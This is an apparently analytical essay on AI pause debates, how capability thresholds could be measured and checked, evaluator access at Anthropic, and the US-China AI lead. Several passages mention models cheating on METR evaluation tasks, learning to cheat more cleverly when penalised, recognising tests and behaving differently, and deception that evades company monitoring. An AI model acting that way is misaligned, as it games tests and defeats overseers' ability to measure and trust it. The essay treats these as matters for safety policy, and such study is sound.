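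One reply is that companies did not invent these warnings to sell products. Slow Boring's *It's not “bad marketing” from A.I. companies* points out that OpenAI's founders held such beliefs long before releasing GPT-2, and that telling customers a product may cause human extinction is poor advertising. This is a good answer to the charge of invention, but it doesn't remove the bias, because a sincere person with a lot of money at stake may still think the case for continuing is stronger than it is.

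Suspicion about motives also applies to companies' calls for regulation. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture concerns makers of small custom models in particular, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article. If he is right, the same company can profit both from scaling and from rules that slow everyone. Its interests don't show whether its claims about danger are true, but they are a reason to let somebody else judge those claims. Amodei's November proposals would partly do this by giving regulators the power to block training. Karpf wrote before those proposals, but his worry about who pays the evaluators still applies.

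### A race that talk helps to create

In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, argues that there was little evidence that China was racing the United States to superintelligence, and that talk of such a race could bring it about. American leaders who believe that China is racing fund a faster programme and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese leaders see this and speed up their own work, which then seems to confirm the Americans' belief.

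Ó hÉigeartaigh and other researchers later studied how the story spread. A Transformer article based largely on their work traces it through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. One example is an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". A danger that only faster development can reduce is useful to someone who wants to avoid regulation.

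This objection concerns *q*, the chance that a rival builds the system even if the developer stops. People who defend keeping a lead treat *q* as a fact about China, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument implies that their own statements and policies can raise it. Still, a race can become real even if it didn't exist when people first described it. By late 2026, Chinese laboratories were only months behind, and showing that American rhetoric encouraged them would not make them stop. The objection is therefore a better reason to check what China is trying to build, and to avoid provoking it further, than to assume nobody else is competing.

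### Perhaps no level is decisive

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption can take decades because organisations, habits and laws have to change. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power it has to change the world. If they are right, there may be no single capability level at which a developer becomes able to make AI safe or a country wins the AI race for good.

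Newport (2026) writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that scaling language models will not be nearly enough. He regards the idea that models will design better successors as a way to avoid the technical question. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi similarly calls predictions of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 baseless, because nobody can say what operations a machine would have to perform to build such an AI. Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that her argument would apply equally to any invention, since nobody can fully describe an invention before making it, yet people do invent things.

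On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed a result that supports part of each side's case. According to Ya Libnan, unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. This was a striking advance for systems that Newport considers far from superintelligence. But experts said the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power, which illustrates that a new capability can have little practical effect.

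The gap can be much narrower for cyberattacks. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did not have to wait for businesses to adopt them. So the normal-technology view is a stronger objection to claims about lasting economic or military dominance than to claims about hacking. The view also undermines the case for a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to get better at withstanding and recovering from harm, and they oppose drastic restrictions designed for a superintelligence they do not expect.

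### "Others would go on"

Developers respond to calls for a halt by saying that their competitors would continue. Anthropic has said that if one laboratory paused, this would "change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* reports that in January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI "such a glittering prize" that restraining it is very difficult for civilisation. Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that even a joint American and Chinese pause would gain only a couple of years unless it bound other countries too.

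Häggström nevertheless wants Anthropic to stop alone. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. He supports "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). The essayist Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause, argued against SURA in autumn 2026. As a fallback, he wants to leave room for the most careful companies to build dangerous AI early, work on its safety, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this fallback has the same practical result as the openly nationalist plan to win the race, since both call for the supposed good side to accelerate.

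Alexander's fallback also requires a lead long enough for safety work. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. If that is right, the company would take the risk of building the system but gain almost none of the time for safety work that was supposed to justify that risk.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company announce that it has stopped its frontier training, move its staff to alignment and product work, and invite rivals to match it. If they carried on, the company could resume. It would lose some of its lead but learn whether competitors "won't pause", which is otherwise only a prediction. Irving concedes that such a pause may be no easier to obtain than a simple one, because the company would have to judge ambiguous evidence about how others were responding. Still, his proposal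 weakens the claim that a company must choose between racing and giving up for good.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks the burden is on those who continue to give a very good reason for building something that might kill everyone. What rivals are likely to do could be such a reason, but only with evidence that the developer's own system would be substantially safer than theirs.

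### How much risk the benefits could justify

Developers also point to the harm a halt would do. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models and allow specialised ones, but they expect a halt might last decades. It would delay some cures and scientific discoveries, and people would die who might have lived. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other threats.

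Häggström warns against applying a risk limit to one release at a time. If each new model carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. A benefit large enough to justify a 2% risk once would not justify taking it dozens of times.

He also asks who agreed to the risk. He doesn't think everyone can have a veto, because that would block almost any large project. He wants elections in which voters understand the danger and candidates argue about it. That would be fairer than leaving the choice to a few executives. But the public would also have to consider patients who would die during a long delay, since they haven't agreed to that either.

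### What would make Anthropic stop?

Amodei's most direct answer is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This condition is hard to meet because a dangerous model shows only that one attempt failed, and a company can always believe that a better method exists. Anthropic could have no safe way to build the next model and still believe that safe AI is possible in principle.

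Some evidence that might seem strong enough to trigger the commitment has not done so. According to Al Bayan, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said in September that the company had no plan for controlling AI smarter than people and was not clearly on course to have one. Christiano says that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the available fixes is reliable yet. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei responded to the dangers he saw by slowing down.

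Anthropic has made a narrower commitment that people can check sooner. It delayed its next model because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and safety, and Amodei says it will wait beyond January if it is dissatisfied with progress on security. To make this commitment testable, Anthropic would have to publish the standard before January and let outsiders judge whether it had been met. A suitable trigger might be a serious form of deception that returns after repeated attempts to remove it, or that an outside evaluator finds after the company's monitoring misses it. Either result would bear on whether Anthropic can build this model safely now.

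### When would a halt end?

Supporters of a halt need a threshold too, though theirs would measure safety rather than capability. A public statement in late 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions:

- Alignment researchers have solved relevant problems successfully for years.
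- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- One globally monitored project would carry out further development.

These conditions are about as vague as the developers' targets. They don't specify how many experts must agree, or how researchers could prove that a method works for a superintelligence without building one. Anthropic's old argument that some problems appear only in more capable models also applies. Researchers could still study existing models during a halt, but they might need a small, supervised increase in capability to test whether a method still works. The agreement would then need a rule for allowing that increase without restarting the race.

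If a developer's target is unclear, scaling continues by default, whereas an unclear condition for ending a halt keeps the halt in place. People who fear extinction will prefer the risk of halting for too long, while those who expect great benefits and little danger will prefer the risk of scaling for too long. A halt could also end before anyone had met its conditions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

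## Can a capability threshold be defined and checked?

A developer's promise to stop at some capability level means little if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. A campaigner's condition for ending a halt has the same problem. A usable threshold needs a measure, a level on that measure that has some connection to a harm, and a way for someone other than the developer to check the result before the next model arrives. No measure that developers and researchers have proposed meets all three requirements.

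### What experts want from a threshold

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how far experts agreed with 98 statements. Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford University ran the survey in September and October 2024. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part, but only about 113 answered the last questions.

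Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that governments should be able to enforce them. They thought neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted different thresholds for different decisions, such as when to examine a model more closely and when to pause development. Most also thought a company should publicly disclose when it crosses a threshold, but they disagreed on what else it should do.

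The experts agreed on what a good threshold would look like, but were divided on how to justify any particular level and on how much weight to give training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. They also agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

The survey may overstate support for thresholds. Schuett and colleagues did not ask directly whether thresholds were appropriate, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable, which some participants said they doubted. The answers also predate the models and incidents of 2026.

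### Training compute

Inspectors can apply a compute limit before a model exists, but the abilities developers can get from a given amount of compute keep changing. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% during 2025. Scores in mathematics and science also rose, largely without bigger training runs, because developers had found better ways to train models to reason.

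A compute limit would have missed most of that improvement. The experts in the Oxford survey widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. A compute limit works better as a filter for choosing which models to test, unless it is as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose.

### Benchmark indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. Models soon get nearly everything right on a popular benchmark, so researchers have to replace it with a harder one, and scores on the two are not comparable. An index makes scores comparable by putting many benchmarks on one scale. It links the easy benchmarks to the hard ones through the results of models tested on several of them. The research organisation Epoch publishes such an index, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

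A high benchmark score does not always mean a model is useful. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) notes that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. Bengio and colleagues add that developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real work.

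An index also has no score at which danger begins. A rise of ten points shows that a model has improved on the tests in the index, but not whether it can now help someone attack a power grid. Indices are better for measuring how fast models are improving, and Anthropic also has a threshold for that.

### Length of task

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times human experts on tasks that range from a few seconds to many hours, gives the same tasks to the model, and estimates the task length, in expert time, at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is called the model's 50% time horizon. It is easier to interpret than an index score, since an eight-hour horizon means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert a working day.

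The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. A policy that names a time horizon without a success rate could therefore be off by a factor of ten.

Cheating can make an even larger difference. In June 2026 METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. To see how this can happen, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It completes 40 of them honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30.

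| How a cheat counts | Success rate | Is the horizon at least 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 40 of 100, or 40% | No |
| Not at all | 40 of 70, or 57% | Yes |
| As a success | 70 of 100, or 70% | Yes |

If a safety framework required new safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold on the 11.3-hour estimate and above it on the 71-hour estimate. With a threshold of 100 hours, only the highest estimate, 270 hours, would trigger the safeguards. The gap between the estimates is large compared with the pace of progress. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best systems' horizon tripled from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. At that pace, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about 20 months.

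The right way to score cheating depends on the purpose of the threshold. A company that wants to know whether a model can replace its engineers should count a cheat as a failure, because the work doesn't get done. A company worried about losing control of the model has less reason to do so, since a model that can get around the rules of a test has shown a dangerous ability, even if it isn't the one the task was meant to measure. A developer should choose the scoring rule before it sees the result, because otherwise it can pick whichever rule puts its model on the side of the threshold it prefers.

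Agents can also perform differently on real work than on test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They therefore still failed more than half of these tasks in October, although METR's lowest estimate for a June model was 11.3 hours. The two sets of tasks differ, so neither result refutes the other. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Averaging such figures could put a model below a threshold that it had already passed in the one kind of work that mattered.

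### Expert judgement of help with weapons

For biological and chemical weapons, companies ask whether a model gives a novice significant help. This comes closest to measuring the harm itself, but nobody can ethically run the full experiment. Specialists instead grade the model's answers to dangerous questions, or researchers give volunteers a harmless laboratory task and let only half of them use the model. The result of such a trial is the uplift:

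uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If 10 of 40 volunteers succeed with the model and 4 of 40 succeed without it, the measured uplift is 15 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31. The result is consistent with a model that gives no help and with one that quadruples a novice's chances. With 400 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 10 to 20 points. However, such a trial would be slow and expensive, and the developer might have a stronger model before it ended.

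Even a precise result needs interpretation. Volunteers may be less determined than terrorists, and a harmless task may leave out the hardest step in making a weapon. Experts must also decide whether 15 points is "significant" help, and two careful panels could disagree. A developer can reduce this discretion by saying in advance what it will do when the evidence is unclear. For example, it could commit to adding safeguards unless the upper end of the confidence interval is below five points. In the small trial, the upper end is 31 points, so the developer would have to add safeguards.

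### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure that does not depend on tasks at all. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave, on average, to the tokens that actually followed. For a text of *N* tokens to which the model gave the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*:

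log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The log-perplexity is (0.693 + 1.386 + 2.079) / 3, or 1.386, and the perplexity is 4. The model predicted the text as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that was always certain and right would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, so lower is better.

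In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a text that its models had not seen in training, and matched them to new abilities:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An internal model | About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. The measure has advantages as a basis for the common limits that OpenAI proposes, because a developer can calculate it before the later stages of training and it does not saturate as quickly as a benchmark.

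Mint's *Explained* quotes several caveats from Pachocki himself. One is that laboratories use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose laboratory A divides a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and scores 0.80, while laboratory B divides it into 200 longer tokens and scores 0.95. B has a higher error per token but a lower total error (200 × 0.95 = 190, against 250 × 0.80 = 200 for A), so B has predicted the text better.

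Labs can correct for this by dividing the total error by the length of the text, a measure called bits per byte. In this example, A scores 0.289 and B scores 0.274. Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, recommending bits per byte for future comparisons. Microsoft could already compare its MAI-2 Base model directly with OpenAI's models, at 0.819, because the models used the same tokens and OpenAI had let Microsoft use the test text.

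A more serious caveat for a safety limit is that letting a model reason step by step before it answers makes it much more capable but does not reduce its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models are almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that time came mostly from reasoning and other training after the prediction stage, so very little of it would have counted toward a perplexity limit.

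Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, either. If it is 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 covers about a fifth of the remaining distance, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 covers half. Pachocki expects small improvements near the lowest score to bring larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, equal steps on the scale would not be equally safe.

There is also no established link between a given score and a particular harm. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects further powerful abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but OpenAI does not know what they will be. A limit at 0.70 would be precise, but nobody could say what it would prevent. Mowshowitz adds that many things improve together over time, so the jump in mathematics may have had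 other causes.

A binding limit would also give developers, who now want a low score, a reason to keep it just high enough to pass. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a snapshot of OpenAI's own code. A developer could probably raise its score on such a text by training on less code of that kind, without making its model much weaker at other things. An outside body could make this harder by keeping several kinds of test text secret.

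OpenAI has not named a first limit. Pachocki says developers should reach a milestone before crossing a limit, but he gives only an example of one, a better replacement for today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. His proposal does not say how to measure that milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). For now, perplexity is most useful for showing that one developer's models have improved sharply and need more tests.

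### Anthropic's twofold speed-up

As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, with AI speeding up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

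Anthropic's early evidence that it was below the threshold was poor. In May, METR (2026) found that the relevant part of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In its August risk report, Anthropic again said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it still held that view in September. Its estimate that month was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

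METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their report on 5 November. They plotted the AECI scores of Anthropic's models over time and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all the evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

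METR's result depended on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR included three, which had finished training between July and October. These newer models made METR's figure higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had estimated in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Anyone who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump.

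METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, the speed-up due to AI alone is:

1 + 0.80 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

On this estimate, AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and other causes accounted for the rest of the increase. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of the confidence interval.

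In informal polls, staff with access to the strongest internal model gave a much higher figure, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run and AI makes the other half 12 times faster, the whole project is only about 1.8 times faster.

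Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on several choices. If all progress counts, the central estimate of 1.9 is just below two, and the confidence interval implies very roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. If only AI's contribution counts, that chance is lower. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that progress in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the speed-up. For example, if models gained 10 points a year then and gain 19 now, the speed-up is 1.9, but against a more normal rate of 12 points it would be about 1.6. The AECI also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress.

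Whether the faster rate is "sustained" is also an open question. It had lasted about a year by October. METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that finding.

After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

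Anthropic can no longer show with much confidence that it is below the threshold, although the evidence does not prove that it has crossed it. When a threshold calls for better security and monitoring, that uncertainty should be enough to treat it as reached. Acting too early would mean paying for some safeguards sooner than necessary, but waiting for a clear result may leave Anthropic with several stronger models before the safeguards are ready.

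Forecasts would have been a poor substitute for measurement. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Evaluators inside the company

Much of the important evidence is inside the companies, so outsiders need access to it. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators with employee-like access, who would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. METR's 11-week investigation was separate from Anthropic's commitment to admit such evaluators, but it gives some idea of what they could achieve.

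METR had access to far more than an outside tester would, including scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to its own list, which Mowshowitz quotes. A reviewer with such access can correct a misleading public account. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

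Access was still limited, because the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. An evaluator who depends on documents and conversations can also miss things that nobody wrote down or mentioned. A permanent evaluator could watch decisions as people make them instead of reconstructing them later, and would also finish reviews sooner. METR published its review of the February risk report in May, and a developer working at twice the old pace makes six months' worth of progress in three months.

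An evaluator's independence depends on how it gets access as well as on who pays it. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though it discloses that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. That largely avoids Karpf's worry about evaluators paid by the company they judge. But METR was at Anthropic by invitation, and an evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has some reason to stay on good terms with it. A law that required access and let a public body choose the evaluators would remove most of this pressure.

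METR's right to publish was the weakest part of the arrangement. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any information not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR admitted that readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to speed up their own work.

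That is a fair reason to hide methods, but not whether the company has crossed a threshold. Evaluators could have an unconditional right to publish a short verdict on each threshold, stating how confident they are and what the company refused to show them. They could give the full evidence to a government agency confidentially. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena Anthropic for the complete report.

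Even with full access, evaluators can only test for dangers that somebody has thought of. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently than they would in ordinary use. Embedded evaluators could check Anthropic's claim that it is below its own threshold. But they cannot see how close the company's rivals are, so they could not check a claim that it must keep scaling because a competitor in another country is only months behind.

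## How large is the lead, and what would slowing cost?

Estimates of how many months a competitor is behind depend on how the lead is measured. Amodei treats the American lead over China as the limit on how far democracies can slow down, so an error of a few months could decide whether slowing down looks feasible. David Sacks used a similar number to argue for speed. In a remark quoted by the non-profit 80,000 Hours, he said that America was "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts".

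### Turning a lead into months

To measure a lead in months, an analyst takes the best current score by one of the follower's models on some test and counts the months since the leader first reached that score. A commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, gives an example. On 23 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 162 on Epoch's index of general capability. An American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had first exceeded that score on 23 April, so China was six months behind on the day of the release.

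Epoch AI makes a similar calculation for every day since 2023. It measures how long it has been since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. By the end of 2025 the average gap was seven months. The largest gap, 14 months, came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

The US lead over China grows by a day each day between big Chinese releases and then drops suddenly, so an estimate made on the day of a release will be smaller than one made the day before. By mid-December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was about eight months.

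The lead in months is also less exact than it looks, because the scores behind it are uncertain. Epoch gives the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 144.6, with a confidence interval from about 141 to 147. Leading American scores rose from 130 to 150 between June 2024 and August 2025, or about 1.5 points a month. At that rate, the interval covers about four months of American progress, more than half of the average lead.

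A lead measured in months can also fail to reflect a sudden jump in scores. If the best American score rose by 20 points tomorrow, the lead in months would not immediately change, because the best Chinese model would still match the same earlier American model. The lead would grow later only if China took longer to cover the extra distance.

### The current estimates

The UK and US governments have made their own comparisons. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the hacking ability of two Chinese models with that of earlier closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. Digital Today reports that the model performed about as well on nine benchmarks as GPT-5 from August 2025. Hindustan Times'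 *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a general range for the lead, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a more speculative figure.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, general index | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 months on average |
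| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Hindustan Times | October 2026 | Researchers' general view of Chinese AI | 3 to 6 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Best Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Late 2026 | Possible gap as curbs on chips and copying take effect | Up to 9 months |
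| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | Public releases, drawing on Epoch and others | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the spread comes from timing. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the Chinese models had gained ground in hacking by July 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate from September that put open-weight models three to six months behind, but says the gap may have grown since because Chinese companies have less access to rented chips and to American models' outputs. Its nine-month figure is an expectation rather than a test result.

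The estimates also compare different groups of models. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but comparing open with closed models would group open American models with the followers and leave out closed Chinese ones. A lead in general ability also may not hold for a particular skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covers a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 could not manage the hardest levels of attack, although it beat GLM-5.2, one of the models in AISI's comparison. If the leaders have improved quickly, a wide gap in scores can still mean a short lead in time.

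By some measures, the lead is almost gone. Published benchmark results for Kimi K3 seemed to put it level with American models launched only 7 to 49 days earlier, but *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, warns against taking them at face value. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a gap of 2.7%, down from 17% in 2023, on Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the answer they prefer. But users may see little difference between two answers to an everyday question even when one model is much better at long and difficult work.

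All the figures in the table are based on models that outsiders can test. For these public models, the best-supported current estimate of the American lead is six to seven months. ChinaTalk argues that this understates the lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Its author personally estimates that this adds two months, which would make the lead eight or nine months.

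### What China gains by following

These estimates measure the lead while America develops AI at full speed. We can't use them to predict what would happen if America slowed, because some of China's progress comes from America. ChinaTalk calls this gain "drafting", after the way cyclists ride close behind one another to reduce wind resistance.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is the best-documented form of copying. American companies now use more than half of their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task many times and learns from what works. A follower can train on the successful answers without repeating all the failed attempts. Hindustan Times reports that a small DeepSeek model went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own strongest model. Because both models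 were DeepSeek's, the result shows how well distillation works but not how much Chinese companies have gained from American models. Anthropic says five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

A follower can also save money by adopting methods that an American company has already shown to work, without paying for the experiments that failed. It can learn about those methods from American researchers' blog posts, from gossip, or by theft. It can also wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice environments for less.

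ChinaTalk estimates how much China gains by following the United States, starting from work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP finds that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States, and suspects that all forms of following together save China slightly more than 6.5 months.

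Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth roughly 13 / 4, or 3.25, months. Distillation, at 6.5 months, is then worth about two doublings, which agrees with the remark by 80,000 Hours that it is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The 13 months is still an estimate for a hypothetical case. Without drafting, Chinese companies might have closed part of the gap by using their chips more cleverly, in which case drafting helps them less than ChinaTalk thinks. In response, ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch, who argues that there is little reason to expect laboratories with few chips to find better methods faster than laboratories with many, which can run more experiments. Chinese inventions also spread to American companies. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft independently estimates that the gap could almost double without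 distillation, a proportion similar to ChinaTalk's.

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady gap between American and Chinese AI since early 2025 is further evidence of copying, because a regular cycle of copying and release explains it better than independent work does. This evidence is suggestive at most, since two countries that improve at the same speed from different starting points would also stay the same distance apart.

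American companies have begun to restrict copying of their models. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, at a possible cost of 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says that when its own testers try to recover a model's hidden reasoning, they now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. But resellers in China offer access through foreign accounts, and hiding a model's reasoning doesn't hide the code it writes or the commands it runs. ChinaTalk thinks programming is where China has gained most from following American models and is closest to the frontier.

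If the defences hold, the lead should widen towards 13 months, near the bottom of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes policy can secure. The change would be gradual because Chinese companies keep what they have already learned. In the longer run, they might also learn to manage without help. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would rarely let ByteDance get ahead.

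### Nine times the computing power, or sixteen?

Writing for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power. He thinks the lead in months is the wrong thing to protect.

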